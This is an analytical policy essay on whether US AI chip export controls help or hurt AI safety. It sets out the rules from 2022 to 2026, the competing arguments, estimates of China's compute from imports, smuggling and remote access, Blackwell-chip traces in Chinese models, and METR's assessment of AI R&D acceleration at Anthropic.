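# Do chip export controls help or hurt AI safety? The factual questions that decide it

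## Chip controls and the two safety arguments about them

Chip export controls are US rules that ban the sale of advanced AI chips, and of the machines that make them, to China or require a licence for it. They also cover countries from which the chips could be re-exported to China. The first broad set dates from October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules, says they protect national security by limiting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips that matter for military advantage. BIS does not cite AI safety as a reason. But the rules affect who reaches the most capable AI first and how much they rush, so they also matter to people whose main concern is AI safety. Some of these people argue that the controls give more time to make AI safe, while others argue that they intensify a race and close off cooperation with China.

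### Why the chips matter and who makes them

Training a large AI model consists mostly of multiplying and adding very large tables of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), first developed for video games, does thousands. High-bandwidth memory beside the GPU supplies it with numbers quickly, and fast links let thousands of GPUs work on one model together. BIS has at various times restricted the processors, the memory and the links.

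Compute means the processing power available for training and running AI models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, attributes most past gains in AI capability to more compute. Developers also need chips to serve paying users and to run the experiments through which researchers find better methods, so a developer short of chips falls behind in those areas too.

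Few companies can supply such chips. Nvidia and AMD, both American, design the ones that most developers buy, while Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the leading designs. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make the memory. The factories depend on a handful of toolmakers. *Where the Chips Fall*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA in the United States. China's best-known alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, which makes the Ascend chips. According to CSIS, the United States first cut off China's access to the chips, then to the software and machines for making them, and then to the components from which Chinese firms might build such machines themselves. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority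 over goods that foreign firms produce with American technology, which can include Taiwanese chips and Dutch machines.

### The rules from 2022 to 2026

An export control usually requires exporters to get a licence, and how strict it is depends on how officials treat applications. They refuse nearly all of them under a "presumption of denial" but may approve them under "case-by-case review". *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report from the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, records US policy changes up to September 2025. Information on later changes comes from BIS and press reports.

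- October 2022: BIS required licences for advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Nvidia's A100 and H100 fell under the rule. Nvidia then designed two chips for China, the A800 and H800, with links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.
- October 2023: BIS began to count a chip's total processing performance (TPP), roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. This caught the A800 and H800. Nvidia designed the weaker H20.
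- December 2024: BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking machine, and added 140 Chinese and China-linked firms to its Entity List, a blacklist of firms that need a licence to buy controlled American goods.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing system for the whole world. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
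- Spring and summer 2025: BIS stopped sales of the H20, then licensed them in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, then its second-best AI chip, if the government received 25 per cent. The matching BIS rule took effect on 15 January 2026.
- 16 November 2026: BIS released a rule on remote access and on five countries from which it fears chips will leak to China.
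- 17 November 2026: Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China.

The H200 arrangement came with conditions. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case whether to license exports of chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay and that it will ship no more than half as much to China as to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The government takes its 25 per cent as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for that test. Whether the law permits this is an open question, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls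 and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

Chips approved for export under this policy are not always delivered. On 24 February 2026, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026, officials approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing was meanwhile encouraging companies to boycott American chips, as CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes. Nvidia did sell China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended in October,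 according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave no reason when she announced that the company had stopped selling AI chips to China.

The rule of 16 November 2026 deals mainly with remote access, which means renting chips in data centres abroad instead of importing them. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that data centres in Southeast Asia have rented more and more capacity to Chinese customers since 2022. This was legal on the common reading of the law, because the controls covered chip sales and the Chinese customers bought no chips. BIS now takes a stricter view of some of those past arrangements, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the agency's assertions about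 them contestable.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the new control. A seller anywhere in the world needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Frontier developers train on many thousands of chips, so the limit covers serious training runs but not small renters. Linked data centres count as one. The requirement also applies if a data centre changes its use after delivery, so chips already in place can come under the rule. Data centres that were serving such customers before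 the rule have from 19 November 2026 until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Computing for commercial recommender systems, which pick products or videos for users, is exempt.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exemption for American companies whose suppliers report their shipments every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's reading, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. The rule tightens checks on whose designs chip factories and packaging firms accept. Huawei had used other design firms as fronts to get Ascend chips from TSMC, according to the Congressional Research Service. The rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, and with it a control on the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow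 whoever holds them to run it.

Congress may tighten the controls further. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence act, though the act had not yet passed. According to the Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, the AI Overwatch Act would let Congress block chip licences, the Chip Security Act would require location tracking for advanced processors, and the Match Act would press allies to stop servicing Chinese chipmaking tools.

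### The argument that the controls help

Anthropic is the most prominent AI developer that holds this view, and most of the reasoning comes from its paper. The full argument has five premises.

1. The controls cut China's compute. The usual gauge is the compute ratio, American AI compute divided by Chinese AI compute, either for the two countries or for their leading companies.
2. The shortage creates an American lead. A lead of eight months means that today's best Chinese models match the best American models of eight months ago.
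3. The lead survives copying and theft. Copying here means distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another; people call it adversarial when the other model's owner forbids it. Theft means that someone steals the weights themselves.
4. AGI arrives while the lead lasts. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans.
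5. The leader spends the lead on safety. It accepts a safety slowdown, also called pacing: it develops or releases more capable models more slowly than it could, to leave time for safety work.

Most of Anthropic's paper concerns the first three premises, and it argues that a lead of 12 to 24 months is achievable if Washington closes the gaps in the rules. It argues more briefly that when Chinese developers are close behind, American companies feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This may well be right, but even if a close race harms safety, it doesn't follow that a long lead helps. The fifth premise therefore needs separate evidence, because a company 18 months ahead of China may be only two months ahead of its nearest American rival, and would then still feel pressure to hurry regardless of China's chip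 supply.

Anthropic also competes with the Chinese companies whose chip supply it wants to restrict. That is a reason to look for independent figures on the lead and on compute, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### The argument that the controls hurt

The 2025 Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* states the opposing view. Its author and the technology entrepreneur Alvin Graylin had earlier argued that nobody can win an AI arms race between the United States and China. The argument has three premises, each containing alternatives.

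1. China was not racing toward AGI, or the United States could have brought it into an agreement to slow down. Racing means committing resources and accepting risks in order to reach AGI before a rival, which is different from investing heavily in AI. A workable agreement would also need verification, the means by which each party can check that the other keeps it.
2. The controls push China to race, to centralise, or to build chips that nobody outside can monitor. Centralising would mean a national project, a state-directed effort that pools the country's chips, researchers and funds to build AGI.
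3. The lead that the controls buy is copied or wasted, so that no gain in safety makes up for the harm.

In The Cairo Review's account, chip controls feed a race driven by fear. Officials in Washington come to believe that the first country to reach AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, so they restrict chips. Beijing learns of this belief and prepares for the same contest, which confirms Washington's fear. As AGI seems to get closer, each government may direct its scarce chips to one or two companies. Safety cooperation suffers too, because global guardrails can't work without Chinese companies and the Chinese government, and American blacklists make it harder for Chinese organisations to attend the meetings where such rules might begin. Anthropic claims nearly the opposite, that talks with China go best when the United States has a large advantage.

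The worry about monitoring is that each step toward Chinese self-sufficiency in chips could make a later agreement to limit compute harder to check. Sellers of American chips keep records, and under the Chip Security Act the chips could be tracked as well. Chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China leave no such records or tracking data abroad.

The third premise also covers publication. Chinese developers often release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. If one of them catches up by copying and then publishes the weights, America loses its lead over everyone, including people who want to remove the model's safeguards.

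The first premise is about the past. Even if the controls were a mistake in 2022, lifting them now could also be a mistake if Beijing has already decided that it can't rely on American chips. Beijing discouraged purchases of the H200 after Washington relaxed the rules, but this is only weak evidence of such a decision. Beijing may have been holding out for better chips, a motive the Congressional Research Service had already suggested in the case of the H20.

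### Which questions decide between them

A question is a crux if a different answer to it would change the verdict. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* gives the example of when transformative AI will arrive. If it arrives within two or three years, the controls could keep China from deploying it at scale. If it takes a decade or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry by then, and the controls will have sped that up. Nvidia's lost revenue is not a crux for AI safety, because both camps can agree on the amount without either having a reason to change its mind.

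| Question | Premise of "help" it tests | Premise of "hurt" it tests |
|---|---|---|
| How much compute do the controls deny China? | 1: China's compute falls | |
| Would AGI arrive while the controls still bind? | 4: AGI comes in time | |
| How long is the American lead, and how much of it rests on chips? | 2: the shortage creates a lead | |
| How much does China gain by training on American models' outputs? | 3: the lead survives | 3: the lead is copied |
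| How likely is the theft of model weights? | 3: the lead survives | 3: the lead is copied |
| Is China racing toward AGI? | | 1: China was not racing |
| Does chip scarcity push China toward one national project? | | 2: the controls centralise |
| Would the United States spend its lead on safety? | 5: the lead goes to safety | 3: the lead is wasted |
| Could the parties verify an agreement to slow down? | | 1: an agreement was possible |

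The "help" argument fails if any one of its five premises is false. The "hurt" argument is harder to refute, because evidence against a national project doesn't address the separate worry about unmonitored chips. Some answers also affect other rows. For example, if China is not racing, the United States would have less need of a lead to slow down safely.

Much of the disagreement depends on how likely an agreement with China is. Someone who puts the chance near zero can accept that the controls worsen relations and still favour them, because an agreement was unlikely anyway. Someone who sees an agreement as the main hope may oppose the controls even while accepting that they create a lead.

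### How much an observation should change the answer

None of these questions has a settled answer, so a reader has to assign probabilities to the competing claims and adjust them by about the right amount when news comes in. The size of the adjustment depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the current odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds.

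Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that China is racing toward AGI, and Beijing then orders its largest AI companies to hand their best chips to a single laboratory. The reader judges that such an order had a 30 per cent chance of coming within the year if China is racing and a 10 per cent chance if it is not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 makes them 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43 per cent. That is more than double the original estimate, but the claim is still more likely false than true.

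The absence of an event is also evidence, though usually weaker. If the year passes without such an order, the ratio is 70 to 90, and the estimate falls from 20 per cent to about 16.

An observation that is equally likely under both views has a likelihood ratio of one, so it favors neither. DeepSeek's strong models of late 2024 and early 2025 come close to this case. The Cairo Review counts them as evidence that the controls cannot hold China back, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had far more compute. Both camps already knew that China had excellent engineers, so a strong model alone is weak evidence for either view.

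It is harder to tell whether the controls have sped up Chinese chipmaking. The research firm TrendForce, cited by CSIS, projects that domestic suppliers will take half of China's AI chip market in 2026. That share alone doesn't show that the controls hurt, because it would rise if American chips disappeared from the market, even if Chinese firms made no extra effort. Some growth would also have happened anyway, since China adopted a policy in 2014, eight years before the controls, to build a world-leading chip industry by 2030. A better test is whether Chinese output of AI chips has grown faster since October 2022 than the earlier trend would predict.

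Ratios can be multiplied only when each observation adds new information, so five newspapers reporting the same Commerce Department disclosure count as one observation.

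## Measuring how much computing power the controls deny China

The computing power that the controls deny China is the difference between what China would have without them and what it has now. Neither number is public. Cloud companies don't disclose how much capacity they rent to Chinese customers, and smuggled chips go unreported. Analysts have to estimate what China has now from scattered records, and then judge what Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

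### Adding up four sources

AI chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, uses this unit to add up China's computing power from four sources as of April 2026.

| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90 per cent range | Main evidence |
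|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Court cases, press reports |
| Domestic chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Chinese company reports |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Reported data-centre deals, tenders |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

The low end of the total is the sum of the four low ends, and the high end is the sum of the four high ends. All four estimates are unlikely to be too high at once, so the range is wider than it needs to be, unless the sum has missed a source. It could miss Nvidia gaming and design cards, for example. According to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises on careers, Chinese firms bought more than a million of these cards for AI work in 2026 because they fall just under the export limits.

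Licensed imports are the best documented, since Nvidia designed separate chips for China from late 2022 onwards. Converting these chips to H100e is harder than counting them. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which come to only 224,000 H100e because the H20 does arithmetic slowly, but its fast memory may make it better than an H100 at serving users. The April total also predates Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, those sales would add only about 80,000 H200s, or about 80,000 H100e. The Indian Express cites a Reuters report of around 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong. Sales of $2.4 billion can't account for so many chips, because each would have cost only $4,000. Either one of the figures is wrong or most of those chips are not yet in Nvidia's China revenue.

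The error is much larger for smuggled chips. The Washington think tank CNAS put the number for 2024 at 140,000, with a 90 per cent range from 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk extended the estimate to 2025 with a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculated the result 200,000 times, each time drawing a plausible value for every uncertain input. News of a single alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of reports by the research group Epoch AI, estimates 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

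Customs records offer a partial check on estimates of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although ordinary differences in how two countries record the same goods can also produce gaps. Malaysia later began requiring export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours. The fall could mean that smuggling shrank or that it moved to other countries.

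Remote access is even harder to measure. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) puts the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The lower bound comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported. For the upper bound, King starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts chips sold to China, chips whose owners don't rent them out, and chips that the leading American developers use themselves. She thinks the true number is probably near the lower bound.

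Later estimates of the rented amount agree fairly well. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, puts it at 1 million H100e in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gave about 1.2 million. Estimates of remote access's share of China's AI compute differ more. According to Singh, IFP forecasts that it could supply a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's share fell from more than a third in April to a fifth in November, mainly because its estimate of China's other compute had grown. ChinaTalk's figure rises to a third if one counts only compute fit for training the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

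China's domestic chips may not reach their advertised speed in practice, and counts of them are less certain than company reports suggest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 Huawei chips in 2025 as a very aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate. Figures from the Chinese site Guancha.cn, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*, later put Huawei's shipments that year at 812,000. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

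IFP's total rose from 2.8 million H100e in April to 4.6 million by October. The rise reflects both real growth and different methods, but how much each contributed is unknown.

Two cross-checks use other data. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* estimated how much compute China's AI companies would need for their known work, and also reached about 2.8 million in April. Its author admits to a good deal of guesswork, so the close match is partly luck. The other check is an official Chinese figure of 2,592 exaflops of AI compute at the end of September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year, reported in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. If officials counted 16-bit calculations, the figure equals about 2.6 million H100e. That is close to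 IFP's total of about 2.7 million without rented and smuggled chips, which an official count would be unlikely to include. If officials counted 8-bit calculations, their figure would equal only half as many H100e.

### What the 16-fold ratio compares

IFP estimates that leading American AI developers have about 16 times the compute of leading Chinese ones. ServerNews describes this as an advantage in training compute, while 80,000 Hours applies it to all of China's AI computing power. The broader reading can't be right, because 16 times China's 4.6 million H100e is 74 million, and the leading chip designers had sold only about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025. IFP's figure for American production in 2026, which Feith cites in a Hudson Institute essay, would add roughly 17 million.

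IFP used the ratio to estimate how far behind China should be on compute alone. Heffernan (2026) reports in *United States vs China* that IFP compared this estimate with Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. Training compute at the leading companies is the right quantity for that purpose, but not for estimating how many users China could serve or how widely its army could deploy AI.

Ratios with other scopes range from 7 to over 100.

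| Ratio, US to China | What it compares |
|---|---|
| About 7 | Where AI chips sold since 2022 ended up, including Chinese-made ones (Epoch AI) |
| About 16 | Training compute of leading developers (IFP, in ServerNews) |
| More than 20 | Compute that each country will own in 2026 (King) |
| 43 to 111 | American production in 2026 against Huawei's (IFP, in Feith) |

Quoting only the last row makes the controls look effective, while quoting only the first makes them look futile. Production ratios exclude chips that China imports, smuggles or rents. Customs-based ratios also exclude chips rented abroad, because they count a chip in Malaysia as Malaysian regardless of who uses it.

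### Traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models

Numerical traces in open-weight models are a new kind of evidence about which chips Chinese developers use. On 12 November 2026 UnemploymentLabs, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, reported finding traces of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100 and H200, in six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. The United States doesn't allow Nvidia to export Blackwell chips to China.

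The method relies on the random numbers that fill a model before training. Software generates them from a single number called a seed. The chip divides this work among its processing units, so the same seed arranges the numbers differently on chips with different unit counts. The H100 and H200 have 132 units, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Training changes most of the starting numbers but leaves some almost untouched, such as those for words that never occurred in the training data. The group tried about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout to find the ones that reproduced these almost untouched numbers.

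It then repeated the calculation on real chips. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell*, a Russian account of the study, gives the results. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of numbers exactly, and an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 matched all 57,344 surviving numbers and the B300 failed. The group also tested 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and got the right answer each time.

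So many exact matches can't be chance, but several explanations fit them.

- A developer could have created the starting numbers on Blackwell chips and then trained on others. It would have little reason to do so, but the weights can't rule it out.
- Some AMD chips can run in a configuration with 148 or 152 units. The group excluded this for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and calls it very unlikely for the other five models, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.
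- The developers could have rented the chips abroad, which on the common reading of the law was legal at the time.
- The chips could have been in China illegally. An American official told Reuters in February that DeepSeek's were probably in Inner Mongolia, as The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* relays, but offered no public proof.

The study is therefore strong evidence that Chinese developers had access to Blackwell chips, but it provides almost no evidence on whether they rented or smuggled them. Outside checks are also incomplete. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report, notes that DePue didn't name the OpenAI and Anthropic researchers who he says confirmed the results, and that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

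The group's estimate of quantity is weaker, and the group says it is not confident in it. It suggests that the five largest training runs needed about 12,000 Blackwell chips, including 4,500 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. A Blackwell chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so 12,000 equal about 30,000 H100e, less than 1 per cent of IFP's total for China. This is a reason not to rely too much on the national total, because a final training run needs a modest number of excellent chips in one place, and most of China's stock is old, slow, scattered or busy serving users. The total matters more for the many experiments that come before a final run and for serving the finished model.

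### What China would have had without the controls

Chinese AI companies also have less money than American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Much of that gap would remain even if Washington lifted all the controls. Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology who testified to Congress in April 2026, also named both capital and chips as limits on China's AI industry.

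Investment plans allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from the controls rather than from lower Chinese spending. Goldman Sachs projections cited by Heffernan put 2026 capital spending at $764 billion for five large American technology companies and $102 billion for four Chinese ones, a ratio of about 7.5. If money alone determined each side's compute, the compute ratio might be near 7.5 instead of 16, which would mean the controls have cut the compute of leading Chinese developers roughly in half. This estimate is crude because the spending figures include buildings and power supplies, and the companies that spend the money are not always the ones that train leading models.

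The effect could well be larger, since Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy the chips they want. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a congressional disclosure that ChinaTalk cites. American officials returned the applications without a decision. At $30,000 each, the chips would have cost about $34 billion, a third of the four Chinese companies' projected spending. Companies seldom prepare orders that large unless they have the money, so the applications are good evidence that the supply of chips, and not only capital, limits the largest Chinese firms. They are weak evidence about start-ups such as Moonshot and Zhipu.

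Beijing's discouragement of H200 purchases also complicates the measurement. The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push* reports that in July 2026, months after Washington allowed the sales, American officials still called shipments "trivial". Some of Beijing's discouragement counts as an effect of the controls, because Beijing would have had less reason to fear dependence on Nvidia if there had been no controls since 2022. But that policy is already in place, so it would limit how many more chips China bought if Washington relaxed the rules now.

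The controls also left large gaps. IFP attributes nearly a quarter of China's supply of computing power to remote access and another fifth to smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. Stricter enforcement can quickly cut off rented chips but can't retrieve smuggled ones. It would therefore reduce China's present supply by a quarter at most, and beyond that would slow future growth.

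### The first weeks of the November rule

The 16 November rule on remote access is a test of how much the largest of these gaps matters. Kimi K3's cluster was estimated to be about fifteen times the size at which a licence is required.

ChinaTalk's model estimates how much later Chinese firms would reach a given amount of compute because of the rule. For every 10 percentage points of rented compute that the rule actually stops, the delay by the end of 2028 grows by slightly more than a month. A six-month delay, the figure in the article's title, would therefore require stopping somewhat more than half of the renting. ChinaTalk treats the share of renting that the rule would stop as the greatest unknown in its model.

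Chinese companies could get round the rule in several ways. The exemption for recommender systems could be large, because DayOne, which runs the two largest relevant sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A company could rent computing power for recommendations and use it to train models instead, and American officials would have to detect the switch. The rule as issued also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States. A consultant quoted in the Hindustan Times article expects middlemen to try Japan or Kazakhstan, and the largest Chinese companies are thought to have stockpiles.

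Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* relays a Reuters report that Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but fell behind schedule. One source said the new restrictions could push the release into 2027. This is weak evidence that the rule works. The rule took effect only on 19 November, with a grace period for existing suppliers until February, so it can hardly have caused the initial delay. Suppliers may have withdrawn early, as Oracle did when it cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent at the start of the month. But Zhipu is an unlikely company for the rule to affect first, because its latest model in DePue's survey carried traces of the older chips, and the consultant Paul Triolo names Moonshot and Alibaba as the companies that rely more on data centres abroad.

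American developers had also begun to block Chinese companies from training on their models' outputs. Chan expects this to delay intermediate releases first, while the loss of rented chips would mainly delay the long training runs behind new flagship models. If he is right, the delays in late 2026 reflect the limits on copying more than the loss of chips, and the rule's effect should appear during 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year if it lost all overseas compute.

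Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, told analysts that the restrictions would slow the training of its Hunyuan models. His statement deserves more weight than an anonymous remark because the head of a listed company has reason to reassure investors, though he also has reason to complain about the rule. Idle data centres are stronger evidence still, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Bloomberg report of excess computing capacity in the region after the curbs. A crackdown on copying wouldn't leave data centres in Malaysia idle. Overbuilding might, but then the surplus should have appeared before November.

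### Which observations should move the estimate

The likelihood ratios below apply to the claim that the rule will end at least half of China's large-scale renting by the end of 2027. They are rough judgements, and their ranking matters more than their exact values.

Licensing decisions would be the best evidence on whether the claim is true. If American officials approve most applications from existing suppliers by February, the claim is probably false, and a ratio of 1 to 5 against it would be reasonable. Refusals would be weaker evidence, perhaps 2 to 1 in favour, because customers can still move to suppliers who hide whom they serve.

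Rental prices are nearly as good if compared across places. If the rule separates Chinese buyers from their suppliers, the price of an hour on a Blackwell chip should fall in Johor and rise for Chinese customers elsewhere. Few other causes would produce that pattern, so a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 seems fair. If prices rise everywhere, the ratio should be near 1, since American demand alone could cause that.

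A single release delay blamed on chips is weak evidence that the controls deny China much computing power, with a likelihood ratio of perhaps 1.5 to 1. Developers miss dates for many reasons, and a shortage caused by US controls is a convenient excuse. Delays at several companies after February 2027 would be stronger evidence, particularly if the companies that depend most on foreign data centres had the longest delays.

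The number of smuggled chip seizures is nearly useless on its own for estimating how many chips China has, because it rises both when smuggling increases and when customs officers search harder. A seizure that reveals a large, previously uncounted network is more informative and should raise the estimate of China's stock, as the Supermicro case did.

Training disclosures have become rarer and easier to manipulate. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform and found that only one notable developer, Zhipu, recorded training on Huawei's Ascend chips. A Blackwell trace in a model whose training clearly began after February would count against the claim, at about 1 to 2. The absence of a trace would mean little, because developers now know about the test and can change how they generate their starting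 numbers. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei chips in 2027, according to Singh. If it succeeds and outsiders can confirm the hardware, the estimate of how much computing power the controls deny China should fall, even if the rule on renting works as intended.

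## Judging whether AGI would arrive while the controls still bind

Keeping computing power from China matters for AI safety only if China still lacks it when AGI arrives. The controls bind for as long as leading Chinese developers would have much more computing power without them. Forecasts for AGI run from next year to the middle of the century, so it could easily arrive before or after that period.

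A ban on chips takes roughly one to two and a half years to affect Chinese models, because Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already own. Without the ban, buyers would have spent 6 to 12 months getting and installing new chips, and developers another 6 to 18 months building a model on them. Bans on chipmaking machines take longer. The Netherlands has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, but the damage to Chinese chipmaking became clear only around 2023. A machine ban adopted today would probably not affect Chinese models before about 2031. The November rule on remote access can act faster because it can take away computing power that Chinese companies are already using.

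The controls also lose force over time, as Chinese factories learn to make substitutes.

### Too late or futile?

Some critics argue that the controls achieve little and worsen relations with China whether AGI arrives early or late. If it arrives within a couple of years, they say, the chips that matter are already in place and new policy comes too late. If it takes until the late 2030s, they argue, China will have had time to build its own chip industry, and the country that uses AI most widely will gain more than the one that makes the chips.

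The usual reply is that AGI could arrive between these two dates. Chip controls adopted in 2025 could affect Chinese models from 2027, and China is unlikely to catch up in chipmaking before 2035, which leaves about eight years in which the controls could matter. The first half of the dilemma also leaves out the controls that have been in force since 2022. Even if AGI arrives in 2027, those controls will have left Chinese developers with fewer chips than they would otherwise have had. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for new restrictions much more than they weaken the case that the old ones have had an effect.

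The critics have a good answer on chipmaking machines, because a restriction that starts to work in 2031 doesn't help if AGI arrives before 2030. They also argue that if AGI is close, cooperation to keep AI under control is the most valuable thing the two governments could achieve, and that quarrels over hardware put it at risk. This second argument is about the harm the controls might do, and it could be right even if the controls bind.

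### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most important new evidence on when AGI might arrive concerns AI's role in AI research. If AI systems take over much of the work of building better AI systems, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic measuring how far this has gone. It published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

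METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement is Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone would also fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. The steeper trend becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are added, so much of it is invisible from outside the company.

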